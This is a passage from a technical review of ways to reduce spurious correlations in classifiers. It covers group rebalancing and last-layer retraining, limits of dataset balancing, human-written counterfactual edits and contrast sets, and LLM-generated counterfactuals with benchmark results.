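| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The standard models here score much lower on CelebA than those in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, so gains over standard training depend heavily on how well the experimenters tuned the baseline.

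All these scores come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are old and small by current standards, but DFR remains a leading method on the image benchmarks. *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% for group DRO, and at 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Alavi reports higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exact edits to the images. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on some benchmarks do poorly on others, and advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like the problem at hand.

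Later work had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in each stage. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance, and retraining only the last layer is a way to get it that takes little compute. However, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best.

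Weights also work better in the last layer, because it often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for a rare class in a simplified model with normally distributed features and squared error. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

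r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the ratio of common to rare examples, r, is 4, but the best weight for the rare class is 7. The best weight approaches r as the data grow. No weight equalizes the two classes' errors once the number of features per example, δ, reaches twice the rare class's share of the data, π. In this setting, weighting beat subsampling, especially when data were scarce. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the model can fit all its training data.

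### Missing labels, empty groups and other shortcuts

Balancing groups requires knowing which group each example belongs to. DFR needs these labels only for a small set, but even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling groups, 19.7 for JTT and 24.4 for subsampling classes.

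Researchers have tried to infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags likely members of rare groups by how a trained network responds to perturbed images, then gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as the rare groups contain. Missing a rare example does more harm than giving extra weight to a common one that the model already gets right. The result comes from a single run on one dataset and is well below DFR's accuracy.

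Pruning removes examples according to a score, such as how difficult they are for a model, so it doesn't require group labels either. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) investigates whether such difficulty scores are tied to spurious correlations. It also warns that changing the data to help rare groups can lower accuracy on data that keep the original imbalance. However, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites research in which pretrained models became more robust after fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset than on a large unbalanced one.

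Rebalancing cannot add variety. If the thousand birds included no waterbirds on land, subsampling would have none to keep and the weight formula would divide by zero. If there were two, reweighting would make the model rely on those two pictures to learn about waterbirds on land. Image generators can fill such gaps with synthetic examples.

Balancing one feature also doesn't balance the others. If the waterbird pictures had the blue cast from the photographer's camera, the cast would still predict the label after subsampling by background. Balancing both features requires eight groups, and if 95% of the waterbirds on each background had the cast, on average only 1.25 of the waterbirds on land in the original data would lack it. Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups.

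Whether balancing helps can depend on the choice of groups. In experiments on four datasets, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that resampling raised worst-group accuracy with some groupings and lowered it with others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that the mix of subgroups in the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others, and that how well a model's internal representation separates the subgroups predicts which case applies. Examining the representation first can therefore help in deciding whether to collect more data on a rare group.

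### Can anyone balance a text dataset?

A model trained on text can use almost any word as a shortcut. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding, all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious, because context can reverse what a word suggests, as "not" does in "not good". By this standard, every word in an ideal dataset would appear equally often with each label.

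In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing cannot rid a dataset of all its spurious correlations. Their first example is a sentiment dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and misjudge "not very good". Eliminating such shortcuts would require balancing pairs of words as well, then longer combinations.

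Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example is the XOR function, where the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would likewise leave nothing to learn in any text dataset. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and still keep enough signal.

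They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this can make sense of a story that doesn't mention how the recipient felt. The correlation sometimes fails, but a model without it would have no sensible default. They add that filtering out easy examples has kept datasets difficult only for a short time. The first models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a commonsense test built this way, and later ones soon reached 93%.

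Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, and they make an exception for social biases, where a default is itself harmful. Their XOR argument rules out balancing everything, but not breaking one chosen correlation, such as the one between birds and backgrounds. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether correlation is the right target. Whether a word is correlated with the label doesn't determine whether changing the word would change the label. In the four phrases, for instance, "not" is perfectly balanced, yet removing it reverses the sentiment. Word counts therefore can't identify the harmful correlations, and Eisenstein concludes that doing so requires domain knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that the label does depend on many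 features called spurious, so a model should not learn to ignore them.

As alternatives, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain when the context is insufficient, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a handful of examples. Using a handful of examples has since become common with large language models, although these models can also pick up shortcuts from the examples in a prompt. Schwartz and Stanovsky also propose adding text in which context changes the meaning of words, such as negation, sarcasm and metaphor. Rebalancing cannot supply this text because it adds no new sentences.

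## Counterfactual texts written by people

People can write sentences that rebalancing cannot supply. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews and to edit sentence pairs for natural language inference. Later researchers reused these edits and got mixed results.

### How the crowd workers edited

Workers were asked to change only what the opposite label required. One positive review called a film a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" that took a "deep and realistic view". The worker who revised it called the film "thoroughly mind numbing", put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes, and added "who are they kidding?", but kept the genre the same. Other workers rewrote statements of fact as hopes, changing a setting that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic".

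The researchers dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews, then took 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed, then randomly kept one revision per review. This left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

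Two workers rarely edited a review the same way. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the word positions that either of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. A review usually contains many signs of its sentiment, and a single revision may change only some of them.

In natural language inference, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Workers revised one sentence and left the other unchanged, writing a version for each of the two labels that did not apply to the original pair. For example, one worker started with the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the hypothesis "Students are indoors", which follows from it. The worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Another worker started with a premise about a man standing on a river bank and the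 hypothesis "He is fishing", which might or might not be true. This worker revised the premise to give the man "only a camera", so that the hypothesis contradicted it. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreement. The researchers discarded about 9% of the data and kept 6,664 revised pairs for training, four for each original pair.

In pilot studies, people took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.

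### Accuracy on original and revised texts

The table compares a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, with BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
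| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a positive word and "horror" as a negative one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so the words' weights shrank when the SVM was trained on both original and revised reviews. BERT lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews, perhaps because its pretraining text included many exceptions to such patterns.

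Models score highly on revised reviews partly because the training and test revisions came from the same editing process. In a harder test, Kaushik and colleagues evaluated five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on a combination of original and revised reviews gave better results than training on an equal number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

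The results for inference were less one-sided. These are BERT's scores:

| Training pairs | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the edits worked better than training on 60 times as much unedited data when the test used revised premises, but worse when it used revised hypotheses. The edits also made one well-known shortcut ineffective, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original test after training on the 500,000 original pairs, but 32.4% after training on the revised pairs alone, slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

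### An explanation through noise

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to ask why such edits help. A hidden common cause influences two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the outcome y. If x₁ is measured perfectly, linear regression gives x₂ a weight of zero, despite its correlation with y. If x₁ is measured with error, x₂ carries some of the information that the error destroyed and receives a weight of its own. When every coefficient and every other variance in the model equals 1, and the measurement error has variance n, the weights are

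weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2n)  and  weight of x₂ = n / (3 + 2n)

With no noise on x₁, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. When x₁ has noise with variance n = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as n grows they approach 0 and 0.5. If x₁ is already noisy, adding noise to x₂ raises the weight on x₁ and lowers the weight on x₂. For example, with n = 1 and noise of variance 5 on x₂, the weights become 0.65 and 0.05.

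A network trained on limited data represents a review's meaning imperfectly, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that this has an effect similar to measurement error. A label-flipping edit acts like an intervention on the causal feature x₁, so the spurious feature x₂ gets no weight even when x₁ is noisy.

The model can be tested by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁, randomizing them should make a classifier rely more on everything else and do worse on unfamiliar data. Randomizing the words that editors left alone should do less harm there, or even help. An SVM trained on the original reviews scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Randomizing the edited words lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Randomizing the unedited words reduced accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by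 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points with the edited words randomized and by 13.6 with the unedited words randomized, so the unedited words were still useful to it. The pattern did not appear when an automatic method picked the important words using a network's attention or gradients.

The experiment on inference also fits the prediction but is weaker evidence. It used only sentence pairs with at least ten words marked as important, which meant that many pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones. Randomizing the marked words therefore destroyed more of the text than randomizing the unmarked words did.

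### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested how well models trained on the inference edits handle sentences from other sources. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 unedited pairs from the same source (SNLI), or on the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They then tested each model on MNLI (MultiNLI), whose premises come from ten kinds of text.

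The edits improved on the 1,700 originals alone but gave no advantage over the same number of unedited pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have come simply from more varied language. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about twice as many as the originals, but the unedited set of equal size contained 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, so it adds less variety than a new unedited pair.

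The model trained with edits did worse than both of the others on a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The added phrase doesn't change the correct label, but the model had apparently learned a stronger link between negation and contradiction.

Equal size is a fair comparison only if an edit costs as much as a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, compared training sets with equal budgets. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and had workers change up to four words of a question, preferably reversing its answer. From 4,000 original questions they obtained 17,000. If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs r, a cluster made of one new question and its edits, c questions in all, costs

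1 + (c − 1) · r

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and put the usual price of a new one at about $0.60. At those prices, one new question and three edits of it cost as much as two new questions. A budget that would buy 1,500 new questions therefore buys 750 of these clusters of four, or 3,000 questions.

They trained RoBERTa on each kind of set. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question (r = 0.6), training on the clusters gave 9% higher accuracy on questions edited by experts and 4.5% higher accuracy on questions from another dataset, while maintaining performance on ordinary BoolQ questions. When edits cost as much as new questions, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. Their workers kept editing each question until a trained model had low confidence in the right answer, so some of the benefit may come from choosing hard questions.

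Whether edits are worth collecting depends on whether they take less time than writing new examples, and for natural language inference they may not. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compared five ways of collecting sentence pairs, some of which gave annotators a sentence to edit. All five took three to four minutes per prompt.

### Contrast sets

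Edited examples that add little as training data can still be useful for testing models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, mostly the dataset's creators, make small changes to test examples, most of which changed the correct answer. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. A model's consistency is the share of sets it passes.

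On ten datasets, models scored lower on contrast sets, which are made of edited examples, than on the originals. For IMDb reviews, BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. For BoolQ, RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%. People scored 94.3% on the original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so greater difficulty does not explain BERT's drop. Most edits took one to three minutes, and a thousand took about a working week. A contrast set can reveal flaws in a model but cannot prove that there are none, because no editor can try every change.

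### Why editing only some core features can backfire

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He offer an explanation for the mixed results. Their argument uses a linear model in which the label y is +1 or −1. The core features have mean y·μ_core and the spurious features have mean y·μ_spur, each with independent noise of variance 1. Both μ vectors have length 1, so the two kinds of feature are equally informative. The weights that minimize squared error are

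w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, y)

Without edits, both kinds of feature predict the label, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. The weights are μ_core / 3 and μ_spur / 3.

In a complete edit, the editor moves all the core features to the average of the other class, flips the label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then correlate with the wrong label in the edited copies as strongly as they did with the right one in the originals, so over the combined data their covariance with the label, and with the core features, is zero. The model's weights are μ_core / 2 on the core features and 0 on the spurious ones, the same robust model that training on the core features alone would give.

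**Incomplete edits.** Suppose the editor changes only some of the core features. The unedited core features, like the spurious features, stay the same when the label flips, so their covariance with the label is also zero. The edited features get weights of μ_edited / (1 + a), where a is the squared length of μ_edited and measures how much of the core signal the editor changed. All other features get zero weight. The model no longer uses the spurious features, but it also ignores core features that it would have used without any edits.

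Joshi and He measure the harm on test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The error is the average squared difference between a model's score and the robust model's score. Without edits it is 1/6. With incomplete edits it is

(1 − a) / (2 · (1 + a))

For four equally informative core features, this gives:

| Core features edited | Weight of each edited feature | Weight of each unedited core feature | Error |
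|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.25 | – | 0 |

Augmentation does more harm than good if the edits cover less than half of the core signal. Joshi and He publish a threshold of about 0.77, but their calculation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features. Including it lowers the threshold to 0.5.

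The threshold also depends on the test. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label as reliably as they had pointed to the right one in training, the error without edits would be 7/18, or about 0.39, and editing just one of the four core features would reduce it. Kaushik and colleagues' revised test sets work this way, because each revision keeps the spurious features and flips the label. MNLI does not, so the same edits can look very good on the revised test sets and useless on MNLI.

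### Transfer from one kind of edit to another

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing a word, or changing a quantity or negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
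|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.16% | 74.94% | 76.77% | 74.36% | 69.25% | 65.76% |
| Word replaced | 79.70% | 68.61% | 71.46% | 69.90% | 66.00% | 61.76% |
| Words inserted | 67.83% | 79.30% | 70.53% | 66.31% | 55.00% | 69.75% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.14% | 76.43% | 75.31% | 71.26% | 66.75% | 70.16% |

Training on insertions gave the best accuracy on insertions but only 55.00% on negation edits, compared with 69.25% from training on unedited data. The negation test had 80 examples, and the gap fell from 14 points to 9 with other random samples of training data. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types of edits, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

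On BoolQ, training on word replacements beat the baseline on all five types of edit tested, though the gain was usually smaller on other types than on word replacements. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits.

### Biases introduced by crowd editors

The derivation assumes that editing does not change the spurious features. But crowd workers told to change as little as possible may rely on the same few edits, which can themselves become cues. When Kaushik and colleagues' workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often.

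Joshi and He found that augmentation strengthened two known biases in the inference data. Contradictions made up a larger share of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and entailments made up a larger share of the pairs whose premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training with edits. On the test with "and false is not true", it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, consistent with what Huang and colleagues had seen. For word overlap, they could not show that the edits made the model worse, because both models got less than 10% of the difficult cases right.

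This outcome depends on the details of the editing task. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, giving annotators a sentence to start from largely eliminated the link between negation and contradiction, and no strong new link appeared.

*Competency Problems* derives a rule for choosing edits so that a word stops predicting the label in the edited texts, considered without their originals. Under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to achieve this is to change the label in half of the edited texts that contain the word. In expert edits of BoolQ questions, the median share of label changes for each word was 43%, and almost no word still had a detectable link to the answer. In expert edits of IMDb reviews, the label changed every time, and words were as closely tied to labels as before. For example, replacing "awful" with "great" and flipping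 the label leaves both words with their usual sentiment.

The rule is consistent with the benefit that Kaushik and colleagues found for words like "horror". When an editor changes a text's label but leaves "horror" in place, the word's link to the label is reversed, and the two links cancel when the original and edited sets are combined. This correction does not apply to words that editors swap. The paper recommends flipping the label about half the time, whichever words change, and checking the edited data for new correlations.

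### Diversity, dataset size and pretraining

Three further experiments by Joshi and He help reconcile the results. In the first, they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of edit types, as the linear model predicts.

They then varied the amount of data and found that edits improved accuracy on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, unedited data caught up and then gave higher accuracy, presumably because new sentences continued to add new core features while new edits repeated familiar ones. This fits the null result of Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300 examples. The proportion of edits matters too. When only 10% of a set of 7,000 examples were edits, training on insertions no longer hurt accuracy on negation edits, which was 77.25% with or without the insertions.

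The third factor is pretraining. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on unedited data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. A model that has already learned many core features in pretraining has less to gain from edits and can lose more if they narrow the set of features it uses. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar drop on the original inference task, where BERT lost 4.3 points when edits replaced unedited pairs.

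The gains on film reviews are harder to explain this way, because Joshi and He studied only inference and question answering. Reversing the sentiment of a long review usually requires several changes, so each revision may cover more of the core signal than a one-word change to a caption. That would explain why BERT still benefited on Amazon and Yelp with 3,400 reviews, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

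### From writing edits to checking them

Researchers have since tried to get more variety than crowd workers provide. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) argues that minimal edits are often too narrow to make a model robust, and reports better results on sentiment from freer machine rewrites. But human revisions have sometimes worked better than automatic ones. In Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human revisions and at most 78.4% with revisions from four programs. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) still favored people over language models for creating data used to detect harmful language.

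By 2025 and 2026, language models were writing most of the counterfactuals, following instructions based on ideas from the human studies. *CoBA* (2025) cites the human-written data as evidence that counterfactuals work, then uses automatic augmentation to address several spurious correlations at once. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* borrows the idea of contrast sets but first finds the word pairs most closely tied to a label. A language model then rewrites the premise so that the same hypothesis, suspicious words included, gets a different label. The edits therefore target known shortcuts, as Huang and colleagues had suggested doing with expert guidance.

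The rule against unnecessary changes has become stricter. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must preserve even awkward phrasing and may report that an edit is impossible, and a second model evaluates the result. These edits change the shortcut instead of the label, and the method also applies them to a trained model's inputs at test time.

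People now more often check a sample of the edits. For *UNMASK* (2026), which uses edits to verify suspected shortcuts in text classifiers, a reviewer read 100 machine-written edits that an automatic judge had accepted. The label was right in 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 inference pairs. In most of the errors, an inference pair had shifted subtly from entailment or contradiction toward neutral, so a human check needs to look for more than obvious mistakes.

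## Counterfactual texts generated automatically

When a program writes the edits, someone still has to control what it changes and determine the correct label for the new text. Early methods controlled the changes closely and often relied on people to label the results. Later methods prompt a large language model to write text that fits a particular label and use other models to check the result.

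### Word-swap rules

The simplest editor is a program that swaps words using a list of pairs, like the one that changed "he" to "she" in the sentence about the doctor. Its designer knows exactly which words will change, but the program can't detect when a swap produces nonsense, such as "he is pregnant". The list also can't determine whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

*CoBA* still uses a list of gendered words, covering only two genders, but relies on a language model for the grammar. It breaks a text into short subject–predicate–object statements, swaps the gendered words in them and has the model write a new text from the result. On StereoSet, a test where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, BERT scored 58.6 after extra training on film reviews and 51.4 when the training also included CoBA's rewrites.

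Rules are less suited to edits that change the answer. In question answering, a program can replace one person's name with another, but *CATfOOD* (2023) notes that finding the new answer requires heuristics or human relabeling.

### Generators steered by control codes

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. It uses eight control codes, which are words in the model's input, such as "negation", "insert" and "shuffle", that specify the kind of change to make. A user can also leave blanks where the change should go. Polyjuice can change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Wu and colleagues suspect that human editors would miss the second change.

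The code does not determine the label. For example, the sentence is still positive if "adults" replaces "kids". Wu and colleagues therefore had crowd workers label the edits. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label. Labeling took about 70% less effort than writing edits from scratch.

Wu and colleagues trained sentiment models on 4,000 original examples plus either 2,000 labeled edits or 2,000 more originals. The edits gave higher accuracy on one set of Twitter posts (90.7% against 88.9%) and about the same accuracy on reviews like those used in training. In natural language inference, a pilot study suggested that edits in random places might be no better than ordinary new data. They had more success when they placed the blanks at chosen patterns such as prepositions, changing a surfboard "beneath him" to one "next to him".

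*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) generates text using codes for who did what to whom, where and when. By swapping two roles, a user can turn a sentence in which a doctor comforts an athlete into one in which the athlete comforts the doctor. Because such edits change the meaning but keep the same words, they are useful against models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

A generator may not follow a code that specifies something unusual, such as an athlete comforting a doctor in an operating room. To reduce this problem, Ross and colleagues also trained the generator on 541,000 examples with mismatched codes and penalized it for producing the mismatched text. The share of phrases with the requested role rose from 60.3% to 70.5%. When they added edits amounting to about 2% of an inference training set, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on HANS, a test of whether models rely on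 word overlap and similar patterns.

### Retrieving and prompting

Large language models made it possible to ask directly for text with a given label. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) first searches a large collection of unlabeled text for passages that could help turn an example into its counterfactual. It then adds them to a prompt for GPT-3, which edits the original example. The retrieved passages supply wording that the model might not have produced by itself.

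*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gets variety by generating many candidates and keeping the best. A parser splits the premise of an inference pair into phrases. Because nobody knows in advance which phrase can flip the label, the method blanks out each one in turn and has GPT-3 fill the blank, given the rest of the premise, the unchanged hypothesis and the label the new pair should have.

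Simple rules then discard candidates that copy the instructions, repeat the sentence pair, overlap too heavily with the hypothesis or use common negation words to force a contradiction. The last two rules target cues that crowd workers tend to introduce. Finally, a larger inference model, the teacher, measures how far the edit moved its prediction toward the new label l′:

shift = P(l′ | new premise, hypothesis) − P(l′ | old premise, hypothesis)

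For example, if the teacher's probability for "entailment" rises from 5% to 90%, the shift is 0.85. DISCO keeps edits with large shifts, and its final dataset has 75,000 examples. A RoBERTa model trained only on these examples beat one trained on all 549,367 SNLI pairs on eight of ten robustness and transfer tests.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts from ELECTRA-Small, a classifier that scores 89.4% on SNLI's validation set. The same network scores 61.6% when given only the hypotheses, nearly twice the 33.3% expected from guessing.

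To find the cues responsible, the pipeline scores each two-word phrase w against each label l:

score(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) · log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor gives more weight to phrases that occur often with the label, and the second measures how strongly a phrase predicts the label. An older score, local mutual information, uses the count itself instead of its logarithm, so common phrases dominate. For contradiction, it ranks "in the" first at 3,269, ahead of "nobody is" at 1,961. Yet only 42% of the uses of "in the" are in contradictions, compared with all 1,784 uses of "nobody is". With the logarithm, "nobody is" comes first at 8.26, while "in the" gets only about 2.2. The new score also links "a human" to entailment and "tall human" to the neutral label.

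The pipeline next samples training pairs that contain the 20 highest-scoring phrases. It prompts GPT-5 mini to make a given new label correct by changing as few words of the premise as possible and leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Entailment and contradiction pairs swap labels, while half of the neutral pairs become entailments and the other half contradictions. One neutral pair had the hypothesis "A tall human standing" and a premise about a man in front of a class. GPT-5 mini described the man as tall, so the hypothesis now followed from the premise and "tall human" appeared in an entailment.

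Two judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then check that the edit is minimal, natural and correctly labeled. They are instructed to treat the premise as a complete description of a photograph, so anything it omits counts as absent. The pipeline discards every edit that either judge rejects. However, one judge is the same model that wrote the edits and may repeat its own mistakes. *UNMASK* uses models from different developers, GPT-4o to edit and Qwen3-32B to judge. It also gives the editor feedback on each rejected attempt so that it can try again.

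The final training set contains 14,631 accepted edits and their originals. Fine-tuning on these alone could make the classifier forget how to handle ordinary pairs, so dynamic balanced sampling adds 29,262 randomly chosen SNLI pairs and draws a new sample for each of the three passes through the data. The learning rate is a fiftieth of the original. As with contrast sets, consistency requires the classifier to label both an original and its edit correctly.

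| Training | Accuracy, original SNLI validation set | Accuracy, originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then edits and their originals only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs kept the whole gain in consistency and cut the loss on the original validation set from 5.3 points to 1.0. Some loss is expected, because the phrases still predict the label in that set. Class proportions may also explain part of the 5.3-point loss, since the pipeline never creates neutral pairs. They make up only about a sixth of the edits and their originals, compared with a third of SNLI. The experiment did not include a fixed sample of ordinary pairs, so it is unclear whether redrawing the sample matters.

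The consistency test uses 468 originals and 468 edits from the same pipeline, all built around the kind of phrase the pipeline targets. It shows that the classifier learned to handle such edits, but not that it would do better on sentences from another source. DISCO's tests on other datasets are stronger evidence of improvement on data from other sources.

### Checking that the model uses the cue

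A phrase can predict the label without affecting the classifier, so *UNMASK* checks whether a cue changes the classifier's predictions before correcting for it. A language model proposes cues as short programs, which can detect single words as well as patterns such as sentence length. After statistical tests, another model edits each cue out of real examples while preserving the label, and the pipeline measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

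In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. RoBERTa also did not use three other contradiction cues that BERT used. A pipeline that selects cues by counting may therefore direct many of its edits at cues that a particular model does not use.

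UNMASK uses the confirmed cues to define groups, then balances the groups and retrains the last layer, without training on its edits. On CivilComments, this gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with hand-labeled groups. Accuracy was 68.2% when single words found by counting replaced the proposed cues, even though those words had passed the same statistical tests.

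### Rewriting texts to remove a cue

Language models can also rewrite every text to remove a cue. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on misinformation detectors in *Truth over Tricks*. They first used Llama 3 8B to add cues to the texts in 16 datasets. For example, false items might sound negative and true ones positive in the training data, with the reverse in the test data. This sentiment cue lowered BERT's average accuracy from 78.1% to 9.1%, so BERT was classifying almost every text by its sentiment.

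Their remedy is to rewrite texts both before training and before classification. The rewrite can be a paraphrase, a summary meant to keep only what is relevant to whether the text is true, or a neutral rewrite, which replaces a suspected cue with a neutral version. The table gives BERT's average accuracy.

| Injected cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
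| General rewriting style | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

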